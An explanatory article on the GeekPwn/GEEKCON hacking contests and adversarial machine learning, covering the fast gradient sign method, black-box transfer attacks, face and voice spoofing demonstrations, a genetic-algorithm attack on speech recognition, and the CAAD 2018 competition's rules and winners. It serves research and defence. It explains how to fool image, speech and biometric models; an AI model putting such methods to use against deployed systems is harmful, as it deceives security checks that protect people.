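# GeekPwn and Chinese hacking contests as venues for attacks on machine learning

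## What is GeekPwn, and what does it mean to attack a machine-learning model?

GeekPwn is a Chinese hacking contest that the security researcher Wang Qi founded in 2014. It has been called GEEKCON since 2023. "Pwn" is hacker slang for taking control of a system, and contestants do this to phones, cars, routers, drones and other consumer devices in front of a live audience. The organisers then report the flaws to the manufacturers. Within about two years, the organisers had also taken an interest in machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from examples to recognise a face, a voice or the contents of a photograph. Fooling such a model differs from breaking into a router because the attacker doesn't need to find a mistake in the code.

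### KEEN, Tencent and DARKNAVY

Wang, who also goes by Daniel Wang, is a former technical leader of Microsoft China's security response center, according to Sixth Tone's *White Hat, Black Hat* (2024). In 2011 he founded KEEN, a security research team in Shanghai. According to a TechNode interview (2018) sponsored by GeekPwn, the team worked mainly on Windows, Unix and Linux until 2012, when it saw how much of Chinese daily life was moving to phone apps such as WeChat and Alipay and shifted its research to match. It also decided to enter Pwn2Own, the international hacking contest that began in Vancouver in 2007.

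At Pwn2Own in 2014, KEEN and a group called team509 broke Apple's Safari browser and Adobe Flash. According to a GeekPwn press release (2018), KEEN was the first Asian team to become a Pwn2Own champion and won five times within three years. The wins brought Wang partners and publicity, and in 2014 KEEN launched its own contest.

The first GeekPwn offered $500,000 in prizes for attacks on smart vehicles, home appliances, wearables, entertainment devices, phones and tablets, according to *$500,000 Prize Hacking Contest Prepared by GeekPwn to Attract Top White-Hat Hackers* (2014), an announcement by Trustlook, a mobile security company and KEEN's American partner. Trustlook supplied some of the targets, including Google Glass, Xbox One consoles and Parrot drones. Sixth Tone reports that most manufacturers refused to take part or even to watch, and that some shut down their servers because they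 feared a public hack would hurt sales. Network failures cut the live broadcast short, and the event was eventually cancelled.

The team then split. In January 2016 the internet company Tencent set up Tencent Keen Security Lab, which describes itself as "transformed from" Keen Team. Many of KEEN's researchers moved there, including Liang Chen, who won at Pwn2Own for KEEN in 2014 and for Tencent in 2016. But KEEN carried on, with Wang as its chief executive, and kept the contest. A press release from GeekPwn (2016) names KEEN as the organiser of an event in Macau that May. A team from Tencent's PC Manager product competed there, using a malicious PDF file to take over a Microsoft Surface Pro 4 and stream video from the tablet's camera.

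KEEN ran GeekPwn, while Keen Security Lab belonged to Tencent. The lab did its own research and continued to compete abroad. *Chinese hackers win US$215,000 for cracking Google Nexus, iPhones at global competition* (Leng, 2016) reported that it won the money at Mobile Pwn2Own in Tokyo in October 2016 for breaking into a Nexus 6P and an iPhone 6s. The names are easy to confuse, partly because the lab's researchers mixed them too. On the slides for *Free-Fall* (Tencent Keen Security Lab, 2017), their conference talk about hacking a Tesla Model S, they introduce themselves as "aka KeenLab or KeenTeam". The Tesla hack was therefore Tencent's work and had nothing to do with GeekPwn.

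The two groups stayed close. Qidan He, who publishes as flankerhqd, worked at Tencent's lab and lists himself as a judge at both GeekPwn and GEEKCON. In 2019 another Tencent lab helped GeekPwn run a contest on breaking into cloud systems, according to a live report by the forum user crownless (2019), in *[图文直播]今年的极棒,看雪又来了,公益集市约起来!*.

In 2023, GeekPwn became GEEKCON under DARKNAVY, a security research company that Wang heads. The contest's own site, GEEKCON (2025), calls it the new version of GeekPwn. Sixth Tone says Wang established DARKNAVY in 2011, but he founded KEEN that year, and the article probably confuses the two.

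### How an entry works

A contestant signs up with a target and an attack and performs the attack live, and judges decide whether the result counts. Sixth Tone describes, for example, the final of a GEEKCON contest in October 2023, which six teams had reached from a field of 93. In a parking lot, masked hackers had 20 minutes to get into a newly released SUV through its onboard computer, while an audience in a Shanghai art centre watched by video. Two attempts failed. With two minutes left, one of the hackers pulled the driver's door open, and the crowd cheered. Wang then announced that the hack would succeed only when somebody drove the car away, which somebody did on the next try.

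Wang's ruling matters because the written criteria are loose. Under a call for entries from GeekPwn (2017), any product on public sale is eligible, and contestants can win by gaining control of a system, reading private data or breaking through a product's original security mechanisms "in reasonable attack conditions". The judges decide what is reasonable. An attack that works only if the victim hands over an unlocked phone would presumably fail that test, but many cases fall between that and a clean remote takeover.

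The audience sees the attack's effect but does not learn how to repeat it. This follows coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it to the maker first and withholds the details until the maker can fix it. GeekPwn promised in 2016 to submit its findings to manufacturers. After two Tencent researchers broke into three brands of Android phone at the 2019 contest, crownless reported that the organisers would pass the flaws to the phone makers and help fix them. The 2025 rules bar both the committee and the contestants from giving details to third parties before a fix.

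The organisers have sometimes named the makers of hacked products and sometimes concealed them. In 2023 they disguised the SUV. In October 2026, after a drone maker's complaint to the police had interrupted that year's event, Tan Xiaosheng, a former chief security officer of the Chinese security company 360, wrote that the contest had not even disclosed the devices' manufacturers. His post appears in *黑客大赛被某头部无人机厂商报警，人员被带走，赛事暂停；华为、字节、小米等都赞助了* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网). Ten years earlier, the press release on the Macau event named Cisco, Netgear, ASUS and Qihoo 360 as makers of routers that contestants had hacked.

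Pwn2Own, where KEEN made its name, has a fixed list of targets, each with a prize set in advance. For the October 2026 contest in Ireland, the Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's programme for buying and reporting flaws, offers $300,000 for a remote attack on a Google Pixel 10, $40,000 for a Philips Hue lighting hub and $20,000 for any of three printers. The contestants for each target draw lots for their turn. Each gets three attempts of ten minutes, and the first to succeed takes the prize. The winner hands over the working attack and a written explanation, and the affected vendor receives the details. GEEKCON's site, by contrast, advertises "unlimited targets and methods".

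Pwn2Own, with its fixed list of targets, also defines an attack narrowly. A winning entry must run the attacker's own instructions on the target or extract information that should be out of reach. The rules for the phone category exclude fake masks and fake fingerprints. Security researchers call these presentation attacks, which fool a biometric sensor by showing it a photo, mask, recording or similar object. The 2026 list includes two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with prizes of $40,000 each, but getting the model to produce forbidden output earns nothing unless the attack also crosses a security boundary, such as the sandbox that confines the agent.

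GeekPwn had invited the other sort of attack years before. Its 2017 call for entries included a category named "PWN AI", for making an AI system stop working or reach a wrong decision, and gave the example of unlocking a phone's face recognition with any face. In 2018 the organisers explained that they divided all entries into those that exploit a vulnerability and those that do not, and that they welcomed both. Becoming administrator of a face-recognition door through a logic error in its software belongs to the first kind. Training a program to imitate a person's voice and get past a voice lock belongs to the second, since the lock's software may have no bug at all.

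### Adversarial examples

Wang told TechNode that his interest in the subject began with reading about generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. He said he wondered whether he could produce a "dirty sample" to confuse an AI system, and that simple changes did confuse simple systems. Ian Goodfellow, who invented those networks and was then a researcher at OpenAI, spoke at GeekPwn's Silicon Valley session in 2016. He showed a picture of a panda to which he had added a faint pattern. People still saw a panda, but the machine-learning system classified the image as a gibbon. This account comes from TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018), another article that GeekPwn sponsored.

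The altered panda is an adversarial example, which is an input that somebody has changed, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Despite the shared word, making one does not require a generative adversarial network. An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The model multiplies and adds these numbers, using values called weights that were set in training, to produce a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is its answer. An attacker who can edit the image can change any of the 150,528 numbers, and looks for changes that alter the answer but that a person would not notice.

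"In any way a person would notice" is hard to put into a rule, so researchers usually replace it with a number called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). It is the most that any pixel value may change. If ε is 8, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The budget only approximates what people can see, since a change of 8 is more visible in a clear sky than in grass. But a computer can check it instantly, and it prevents an attacker from pasting in a picture of a gibbon.

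A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand. With a model that has 1,000 labels, a non-targeted attack on the panda has 999 ways to succeed and a targeted attack has one, so the targeted attack is normally much harder for the same ε. For both kinds, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of altered images that produce the error the attacker wants. The rate means little without the budget, because almost any attack succeeds if it may change the image enough.

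### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest way of finding a good setting for all those dials is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2014 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is one line long:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list showing how fast the loss would change if each pixel value increased slightly. The sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1. The attacker computes the gradient once, then raises by ε every pixel value whose increase would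 raise the loss and lowers all the others by ε. The attacker then resets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255.

The attack can discard the size of the gradient because the limit ε applies to each pixel value separately. A small change to one value does not allow a larger change to another, so the attacker loses nothing by changing every value by the full ε, and only has to choose whether to raise or lower each one.

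A toy model shows why this does so much damage. The model has 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 10. It multiplies each input by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results to get a score. It outputs "panda" if the score is above zero and "gibbon" if it is below. In this example, a picture of a panda scores +0.5, so the model classifies it correctly.

The attacker may move each input by 0.1, or one per cent of its range. Where the weight is +0.01 the attacker lowers the input by 0.1, and where it is −0.01 the attacker raises it by 0.1. Each of these changes takes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 off the score, which is next to nothing. There are 1,000 of them, though, and they all pull the same way:

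1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

The score drops from +0.5 to −0.5 and the model says gibbon. No single input has moved by more than one per cent.

Random noise of the same strength would have barely changed the score. If each input moved randomly up or down by 0.1, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03. The attack shifts the score about thirty times as much only because its changes are coordinated. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail against this attack, because random noise hardly ever produces the combination of changes that the gradient points to.

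The effect grows with the number of inputs. If the weights stay the same size but the model takes the 150,528 inputs of a small colour photograph, an attacker can move the score by 1 by changing each input by less than 0.001.

Unlike a simple sum, a real classifier stacks many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so the gradient describes the slope only close to the original image, and a single step along it can fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that, over short distances, networks still behave enough like simple sums for one step to work often. In a targeted attack, J instead measures the distance from the label the attacker wants, and the plus in the formula becomes a minus because the attacker is trying to reduce the loss.

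### Attacking a model from outside

The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's internals, and black-box if the attacker doesn't know them and can at best submit inputs and see the outputs. A contestant attacking a shop-bought phone on stage is normally in the black-box position, because the maker does not publish the weights of its face-recognition model.

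Adversarial examples built for one model often work on others too, which is called transfer. An attacker who doesn't have the target's weights can therefore use a surrogate model, a stand-in that may be a published classifier or one the attacker has trained on similar pictures. The attack on the surrogate is white-box, so the attacker can compute the gradient, use it to build the altered image, and then submit that image to the real target. The usual explanation is that models which learn the same task from similar data come to rely on similar features of the image, so a pattern that misleads one tends to mislead another. Transfer is far from certain, and it generally works less well for targeted attacks, since two models may both misclassify a panda but give it different wrong labels.

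All of this assumes the attacker can give the model an image file with exact pixel values, as contestants could in the online competition GeekPwn launched in 2018. An attacker in front of a phone's camera has no such control. A change of three steps in the colour of one pixel does not reliably survive printing, room lighting and camera noise, so an attack on a physical device has to use something the lens can pick up, such as a printed photo, a pattern on paper or a mask.

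## How did contestants fool face and voice recognition on stage?

Ian Goodfellow's panda was an image file, but GeekPwn's organisers took a broader lesson from his talk at their 2016 Silicon Valley session. By their account, he showed that altered images could easily fool picture recognition in the real world, and hackers can exploit such errors. Their dates are slightly inconsistent. They say they began researching the subject and recruiting specialists at the end of 2015, but they also credit the 2016 talk with drawing their attention to it. The 2017 contest was the first with a session on AI security.

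The session took two kinds of entry. For "PWN AI", contestants could attack any public AI service or product, or a software framework such as TensorFlow or Caffe, which developers use to build models. The organisers suggested, for example, making a self-driving system fail to detect certain obstacles. "AI PWN" meant attacking with AI, for instance by working out a password from a video of somebody's hands, or by solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

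The categories overlap, since both the attack and the lock use AI when a synthetic voice opens a voice lock. They also don't separate entries by which part of the product failed, which anyone fixing the product needs to know.

A face lock has only a few parts. When the owner enrols, a model f turns a photograph of the face into a list of numbers, and the lock stores that list as a template, t. When somebody comes to the door, the lock takes a new photograph x, computes f(x) and compares the result with t. It opens if the two are similar enough, which means that the similarity exceeds some threshold τ:

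similarity(f(x), t) > τ

An attacker can break into the software around the model and replace t, lower τ or skip the comparison. An attacker can also deceive the sensor by holding up a likeness of the owner, so that x shows the owner's face even though someone else is at the door. A third option is to attack the model itself by searching for an x that no human would mistake for the owner but whose f(x) is still close to t. GeekPwn's audiences saw all three kinds of attack between 2017 and 2019, though not always on a face lock.

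### The software around the model

In October 2017 a contestant who went by "tyy", a computer science graduate of Zhejiang University, got through a face-recognition door in Shanghai in two and a half minutes, according to Yicai Global's *Female Hacker Cracks Facial Recognition System Bicycle Sharing Apps in Minutes* (2017). She said an attacker could use flaws in the system to change the stored face information directly and then pass with any face. The Chinese news site 环球网 attributed the trick to a logic error in the door's access control in its preview of the following year's contest, *全球顶尖黑客大赛GeekPwn2018喊你去拉斯维加斯* (2018). Neither article names the product.

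In the notation above, tyy changed t and left f alone. If an attacker overwrites the owner's template with one made from the attacker's own face, f(x) and t agree closely when the attacker steps up to the camera, because both describe the same person, and the door opens. The recogniser has correctly matched two records of one face, so it has not been fooled. "Any face" presumably means any face that the attacker has first written into the records.

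At the same contest, tyy hacked four bicycle-sharing apps in less than a minute. She extracted one user's routes, riding times, location and account balance, then copied the data to a second phone, whose owner could borrow a bike without the first user's knowledge. The door attack required much the same skill, which is finding data that a program wrongly accepts. Most of the day's other targets were also ordinary electronics. Shine's *Hackers show skills at contest* (2017) reports 80 contestants and 40 devices and services, including payment terminals, routers and cloud storage.

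A hacker would count tyy's attack on the door lock as AI security, because the lock was sold on its face recognition and let a stranger in. GeekPwn's definition of "PWN AI" covered whole products and required only a wrong decision. A machine-learning researcher would answer that nothing happened to the AI. The attack would still work if the recogniser were perfect. With small changes, it would also work on a keypad lock with no AI, where the attacker would overwrite the stored PIN. The demonstration therefore gives no information about how well the model tells faces apart, and retraining the model would not have kept tyy out. The maker had to correct the program, whereas a defender against Goodfellow's panda has to change the model or the images that reach it.

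The practical argument for the hacker's definition is that real attackers take the easiest way in, which six years later could still be through the software. Wang, Luo and Lau (*The Living Dead*, 2023) analysed 18 face-recognition kits for Android, packages of code that app developers take from another company instead of writing their own. They looked for weaknesses in how a system's parts fit together and exchange messages, and their attacks needed no deepfake.

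Voice products have the same weakness. At GeekPwn in 2019, Wu Zhibo and Zhou Kun took a little over a minute to gain full control of a Philips smart speaker, according to a report from the event by the forum user crownless. Without having to imitate anyone's voice, they made the speaker play sounds of their choice, replaced its start-up tone and used it to cast votes on a website.

### The sensor

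Better matching does little to stop a presentation attack, because an accurate photograph of the owner should match the owner's template. Makers therefore add liveness detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the sensor. In *Biometric Authentication Under Threat*, Chen, Ma and Ma (2019) divide authentication into collecting the biometric, preprocessing it, detecting liveness and matching features. They call liveness detection the Achilles' heel now that biometric data leaks and AI makes better forgeries.

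The three work at Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, a security research group that demonstrated GeekPwn's clearest presentation attack a few months later. A member of the audience left a fingerprint on a drinking glass. The team photographed the print, reconstructed it with its own app and made a physical copy, which several fingerprint readers accepted. According to crownless, the readers used optical, capacitive and ultrasonic sensing. That range is impressive because these sensors measure different physical properties, so a copy that fools one may not fool another. Chen Yu, one of the contestants, told people not to panic and to wipe away their fingerprints, and the lab said it was already discussing the problem with manufacturers.

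According to a speaker biography from the security conference HITB, Apple acknowledged Wish Wu, a researcher at the payments company Ant Financial, for bypassing the iPhone X's Face ID with a fake face made of paper. Face ID measures depth, so an ordinary flat photograph should not fool it.

At GeekPwn in Shanghai in 2017, five teams used AI speech synthesis to get past voice authentication, according to 环球网. The target was speaker verification, which checks who is talking, not speech recognition, which works out what somebody said. The report gives no device names, scores or number of attempts, so it shows that the attack was possible on that stage but gives little evidence of how hard it was.

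Playing back a recording of the real person may have been easier than synthesizing a voice. Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues argue in *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge* that this attack, called replay, is the greatest threat to speaker verification. Their first common evaluation, in 2015, concentrated on synthetic and converted speech, and the 2017 round turned to replay. Replay needs no machine learning, but a recording contains only what the victim happened to say. A system that requires a new phrase each time can therefore defeat it, though a synthetic voice could say the new phrase.

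Sahidullah and colleagues write in *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* that shared databases and protocols made meaningful comparisons between defences possible for the first time. Five successful attacks in front of judges don't allow such a comparison, because nobody knows how many real users the same locks would have rejected or how many cruder fakes they would have caught.

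### The model itself

A good imitation of a voice would fool many people as well as the machine, but an adversarial example need not resemble the target to a human. Zhang Xiongwei and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *说话人验证系统攻击方法的研究现状及展望*, a Chinese survey that divides attacks on speaker verification into spoofing and adversarial attacks.

GeekPwn's 2018 event in Las Vegas included a research talk on adversarial audio by Taori and Kamsetty (2018), two undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. The talk was not a contest entry. The paper behind it, *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018), gives the hypothetical example of a television advertisement that sounds normal to people but that an Amazon Alexa interprets as an order for 100 headphones. The attacker starts with a harmless clip x and a chosen phrase,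 then looks for a small disturbance δ that makes the recogniser transcribe x + δ as that phrase.

Their target was DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that Baidu designed and Mozilla released as open source. DeepSpeech divides audio into 50 frames per second and, for each frame, assigns a probability to every letter, the space and a special blank symbol. A decoder turns these probabilities into text by taking the most likely symbol in each frame, merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. If "–" is the blank, "aab––b" becomes "abb".

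Many frame-by-frame sequences produce the same text, so the probability of a phrase is the sum over all of them. Take a clip of only two frames and the target "a". The sequences "aa", "a–" and "–a" all decode to it. If the letter a has probability 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, and the blank has the rest, the total is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

This number can rise even when the transcript stays the same, so the attacker can use it to tell whether a change to the clip helped.

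The attack starts with a population of copies of the original clip and runs a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding. In each generation the program scores every clip by how probable it makes the target phrase. It picks high-scoring clips as parents, builds each child by taking about half its values from each parent, and adds random noise to some of the values. The noise stays above 7 kHz, where human hearing is less sensitive. When the scores stop improving, the program raises the probability of noise, p:

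p_new = α · p_old + β / |current score − previous score|

Here α and β are constants. A small difference between the scores makes the last term large, so a stalled search mutates more and has a better chance of escaping.

Random search becomes inefficient when the transcript is nearly right. Once the transcript is within two single-character edits of the target, the program instead estimates the gradient by slightly changing one value of the waveform at a time and recording how the score changes. Testing all 80,000 values in a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries for a single step, so the program tests 100 chosen at random.

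Taori and colleagues tested this attack on 100 clips, each with a random two-word target, for up to 3,000 generations. DeepSpeech transcribed 35 per cent of the altered clips exactly as intended, and 22 per cent reached their target within 1,000 generations. The altered waveforms had a 94.6 per cent correlation with the originals. The paper lists a 100 per cent success rate for an earlier white-box attack on the same recogniser.

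The paper's other headline figure is a similarity of 89.25 per cent between the transcripts and the targets, which overstates how closely they matched. The average transcript was 2.3 characters off. The formula divides that error by the length of the original clip's transcript, which must have been about 21 characters for the numbers to fit. A target of two common English words and a space is only about 11 characters long, so roughly one character in five was wrong relative to the target's length.

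The attack was also less practical against a home speaker than the Alexa example suggests. It needed DeepSpeech's probabilities, which a smart speaker doesn't give its users. The experimenters switched off the decoder's search through 500 candidate sequences, which normally makes transcription more robust. The program also edited sound files directly, so the noise didn't have to work when played through a loudspeaker in a room. In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) built a surrogate of the part of Alexa that listens for its name, composed background music that stopped the surrogate from responding, and then tested the music on the real Alexa. Their aim was more modest, because making a device miss one word is easier than making it hear a particular sentence.

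GeekPwn started the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) in 2018, and in 2019 it had contestants attack models in front of cameras. 环球网's *GeekPwn2019打响极客下一战,剑指产业互联网安全* (2019) announced three CAAD contests, for images, speech and "invisibility". The entrants included master's and doctoral students from Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, and AI security researchers from Tencent.

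In the invisibility contest, audience members held printed sheets of paper to their chests and stood in front of a camera. crownless reports that three teams, Hiding Cat, NISLer and TSAIL, hid people from YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. At its common input size of 416 by 416 pixels, YOLOv3 proposes 10,647 boxes per image, scores each for how likely it is to contain an object and what kind, and discards those with low scores. To hide a person, a pattern has to lower the score of every box that would otherwise have marked them, and it has to work even after being printed, moved by hand and filmed. The pattern exploits what the model has learned and isn't a likeness of anything. Holding the sheet flat towards the lens helps, but crownless gives no distances, angles or failure counts.

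The image contest ended with a face task. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua, got a classifier to label the football commentator Huang Jianxiang as Ivanka Trump, and won with 229.77 points over three rounds. The classifier's confidence in "Ivanka" was very low, but this sort of classifier always returns its top label, and the rules counted it. A face lock that required a minimum confidence might well have stayed shut, so the win is better evidence about the classifier than about face locks. Yicai Global's *Chinese Hackers Crack Amazon Code So That Anyone Can Be Arnold Schwarzenegger* described a similar stunt from 2018, in which another team made Amazon's recognition service mistake a television host for Schwarzenegger.

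### Spoofing in 2025 and 2026

Voice cloning has since become a problem for the police and the courts. In *面向克隆语音的目标说话人鉴别方法*, Su Zhaopin and colleagues, including forensic examiners from Anhui province, tried to identify whose voice a cloned recording imitates. Ordinary speaker recognition struggles with this because a clone has both the target's timbre and traces of the person whose speech the software converted.

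Attackers can also combine a fake voice with adversarial noise. Some detectors identify which method produced a fake voice, as well as whether a voice is fake. Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2025) warn in *Robust Adversarial Defense Boundary-Based Speech Forgery Method Recognition* that a forger could mislead such a detector by adding an inaudible perturbation. Their defence applies random transformations to every recording, in training and in use, so that the forger cannot predict exactly what the model will receive. It also trains the model to be less sensitive to small changes near the boundary between two answers.

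Research on attacks also continues. In July 2026 the Chinese *Journal of Software* published *说话人信息引导的高性能音频对抗攻击*, by Chen Jiayuan and colleagues, on using information about the speaker to guide adversarial attacks on audio. It cites a 2019 paper on making image attacks transfer better between models.

Zhejiang University, where tyy studied, now teaches voice security. Ji Xiaoyu's lecture slides (2026) divide the subject into how a device senses sound, recognises the words, recognises the speaker and works out what the speaker wants.

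## How was the 2018 competition run, and who won?

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) took place mostly online. Contestants wrote programs that either altered photographs or classified them, and the organisers ran the programs against one another. GeekPwn also held two live versions in 2018, one in Las Vegas in August and one in Shanghai in October, where the Schwarzenegger stunt took place.

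Accounts differ on who started CAAD. In April 2018, 环球网 reported that GeekPwn had led its creation, working with the AI research group Google Brain and the University of California, Berkeley. In its press release on the results, GeekPwn (2018) credits three researchers with launching it: Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain, and Dawn Song, a computer science professor at Berkeley. Kurakin and Goodfellow had organised a nearly identical contest the year before, so the design was largely theirs. GeekPwn provided the venue and publicity.

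According to TechNode, registration ran from 10 May to 31 August, with $100,000 in prizes. Its list of advisers and judges includes Kurakin, Song, Wang Haibing of GeekPwn's own lab, and Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University. Zhu also instructed TSAIL, the Tsinghua team that became one of the strongest entrants. Software did the scoring online, so judges had little room to favour anyone there, and there is no sign that Zhu tried. The judges had more to decide at the live contests.

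### The 2017 contest

CAAD was modelled on a competition at the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that researchers who test their own defence against known attacks can easily miss the attack that would break it, and that researchers who invent an attack can't easily tell whether it is strong or the defence was badly built. They wanted a contest because independent teams that are all trying to win test attacks and defences harder.

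The contest had tracks for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defence. An attack program received photographs and had to return altered versions. In the targeted track, each photograph came with an assigned wrong label. A defence program received altered photographs and had to name what they originally showed. Attackers could not see the defences or send them trial images, so they had to develop their attacks on their own surrogate models and rely on those attacks transferring to the defences.

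The organisers collected new photographs that fitted the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 labels, so teams could reuse published ImageNet classifiers but nobody could have trained on the test pictures. An existing classifier proposed the labels and people checked them, which favoured pictures that such classifiers already labelled correctly. In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) later found that three published classifiers misclassified only 1.9 to 3.5 per cent of the unaltered practice images, so the attacks caused nearly all the errors in the contest.

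Teams had 1,000 images for practice, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final round. They split the secret images into 50 batches of 100 and drew a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch. They ran every attack on every batch and trimmed any change that went over the budget. For example, if the budget was 16 and an attack had changed a pixel value from 100 to 130, the software set it to 116. Then they gave all the altered images to every defence. The organisers used 100 rented cloud machines and ran each program in an isolated container because the code was untrusted.

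An attack earned a point each time one defence misread one of its images. As a formula, the score of a non-targeted attack a was

S(a) = 1/(|D| · N) × Σ_d Σ_k [d(a(I_k)) ≠ y_k]

Here I_k is the kth of N images, y_k is its correct label, a(I_k) is the altered version, and d is one of the |D| defences. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The score is therefore the share of all pairings of a defence and an image in which the defence got the answer wrong. A targeted attack earned the point only if the defence gave the assigned label. The score of a defence d was the share of altered images it read correctly, averaged over all |A| attacks of both kinds:

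S(d) = 1/(|A| · N) × Σ_a Σ_k [d(a(I_k)) = y_k]

Teams submitted 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. If a program crashed or ran out of time on any image, the organisers did not use it to score its opponents. Dividing the winners' point totals by their final scores gives 145 attacks and 105 defences that ran without either problem. With 5,000 images, that makes about 76 million combinations of attack, defence and image.

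TSAIL won all three tracks. Its non-targeted attack scored 78.2 per cent, its targeted attack 40.2 per cent and its defence 95.3 per cent. The defence score is an average over many attacks, most of them mediocre, so it does not mean the problem was nearly solved. Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most. TSAIL's was 11.8 per cent, and the best, 53.6 per cent, belonged to an entry that had finished 24th.

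### What CAAD changed

Sharma and colleagues, CAAD's overall winners, call its rules "nearly identical" to those of 2017, except for a larger perturbation budget and a tighter time limit. Xie, Wu and colleagues, who won the defence track, report in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) that CAAD also replaced the average in the defence score with an "all-or-nothing" rule.

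| | NIPS 2017 | CAAD 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget (ε) | 4, 8, 12 or 16, drawn for each batch | 32, fixed and known in advance |
| Time limit | 100 images in 500 seconds | 1,000 images in 1,000 seconds |
| Time per image | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| Graphics processor | Nvidia Tesla K80 | Nvidia Tesla P100 |
| Defence score | Average accuracy over all attacks | Share of images read correctly in every attacked version |
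| Defence entries | 107 | More than 20 |

The larger budget helped attackers. With ε at 32, a pixel value can end up anywhere in a range that covers a quarter of the scale. This helped most in the non-targeted track, where a stronger disturbance usually makes an error more likely. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, and extra strength alone doesn't do that. A person would also notice many changes of this size, although the subject of the photograph would normally remain recognisable. CAAD's attack results are therefore weaker evidence about invisible tampering than the 2017 results.

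Because the budget was fixed and public, attackers and defenders could both prepare for a single value, and defenders knew the most that any pixel's value could have changed.

The time limit worked against attacks that improve an image step by step, as TSAIL's did in 2017, because every step requires a new gradient from each surrogate model. The faster graphics processor partly made up for the lost time, but Sharma and colleagues still had to cut the non-targeted version from 10 steps to 7 to run it on the same eight surrogates. For targeted attacks, the maximum fell from 20 steps to 10. The tighter limit favoured methods that do the heavy computation beforehand, and the team won the non-targeted track with a network trained in advance to produce the disturbances directly. The larger batches also left slightly more time for the attack itself, since a program that needs 50 seconds to load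 its models would have spent a tenth of its time loading them in 2017 but only a twentieth in 2018.

The all-or-nothing rule changed the defence track far more than either of these. A defence now earned credit for an image only if it correctly read every version that the attackers had made of it:

S(d) = 1/N × Σ_k Π_a [d(a(I_k)) = y_k]

The product Π equals 1 only if every bracket equals 1. Suppose 48 attackers each alter the same photograph and a defence classifies 47 of the results correctly. It would earn 47/48 of the credit for that photograph under the 2017 rule and none under the 2018 rule. A defence that was right 95 per cent of the time against each of the 48 attacks, with independent errors, would score 0.95^48, or about 8.5 per cent, under the 2018 rule.

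In practice, attacks built on the same surrogates tend to succeed on the same images, so a defence's mistakes aren't independent and its score is higher than it would be if they were. But the score can't exceed the defence's accuracy against the attack it handles worst. This rule is closer to how security people judge a system, by whether any single attack can break it. It also rewarded teams that entered both sides of the contest, since they had already seen one of the attacks they would face. Sharma and colleagues, for example, adjusted their defence to cope with their own attack.

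How CAAD scored attacks is less clear, because neither winning team gives a formula. An attack's score was probably still the average share of defences it fooled, since Sharma and colleagues treat the rest of the format as unchanged. But their paper omits the new rule for defences, so it isn't a complete guide to the scoring.

Contestants in CAAD could also start from the previous year's best programs, because the 2017 organisers had required teams to publish their code. When Sharma and colleagues submitted TSAIL's old non-targeted attack to a practice round, with fewer steps and a larger budget, it came only seventh, so other entrants had evidently improved on it already. The team NorthwestSec also started from a 2017 entry, according to *CAAD-2018 Targeted Attack方向季军技术报告*, a summary of its technical report on the Chinese developer site CSDN. The team took toshi_k's attack and tuned the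 choice of surrogates and the step size.

### The results

GeekPwn announced the winners in Shanghai on 24 October 2018 and published the full list a month later.

| Place | Prize | Non-targeted attack | Targeted attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,000 | ysharma1126 | ysharma1126 | FAIR & JHU |
| 2 | $9,000 | Labmem2018 | TSAIL | TSAIL |
| 3 | $6,000 | TSAIL | NorthwestSec | ysharma1126 |
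| 4 | $1,000 | NorthwestSec | Teaflow | dlight |
| 5 | $1,000 | Teaflow | RNG | Kunlin |

A team based in North America and Europe won this Chinese contest overall. Its members were Yash Sharma, a research intern at Borealis AI; Tien-Dung Le, a data scientist with a doctorate in robotics from Japan; and Moustafa Alzantot, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles. They later released their code as *caad 18* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018), in which they report the same three places as GeekPwn.

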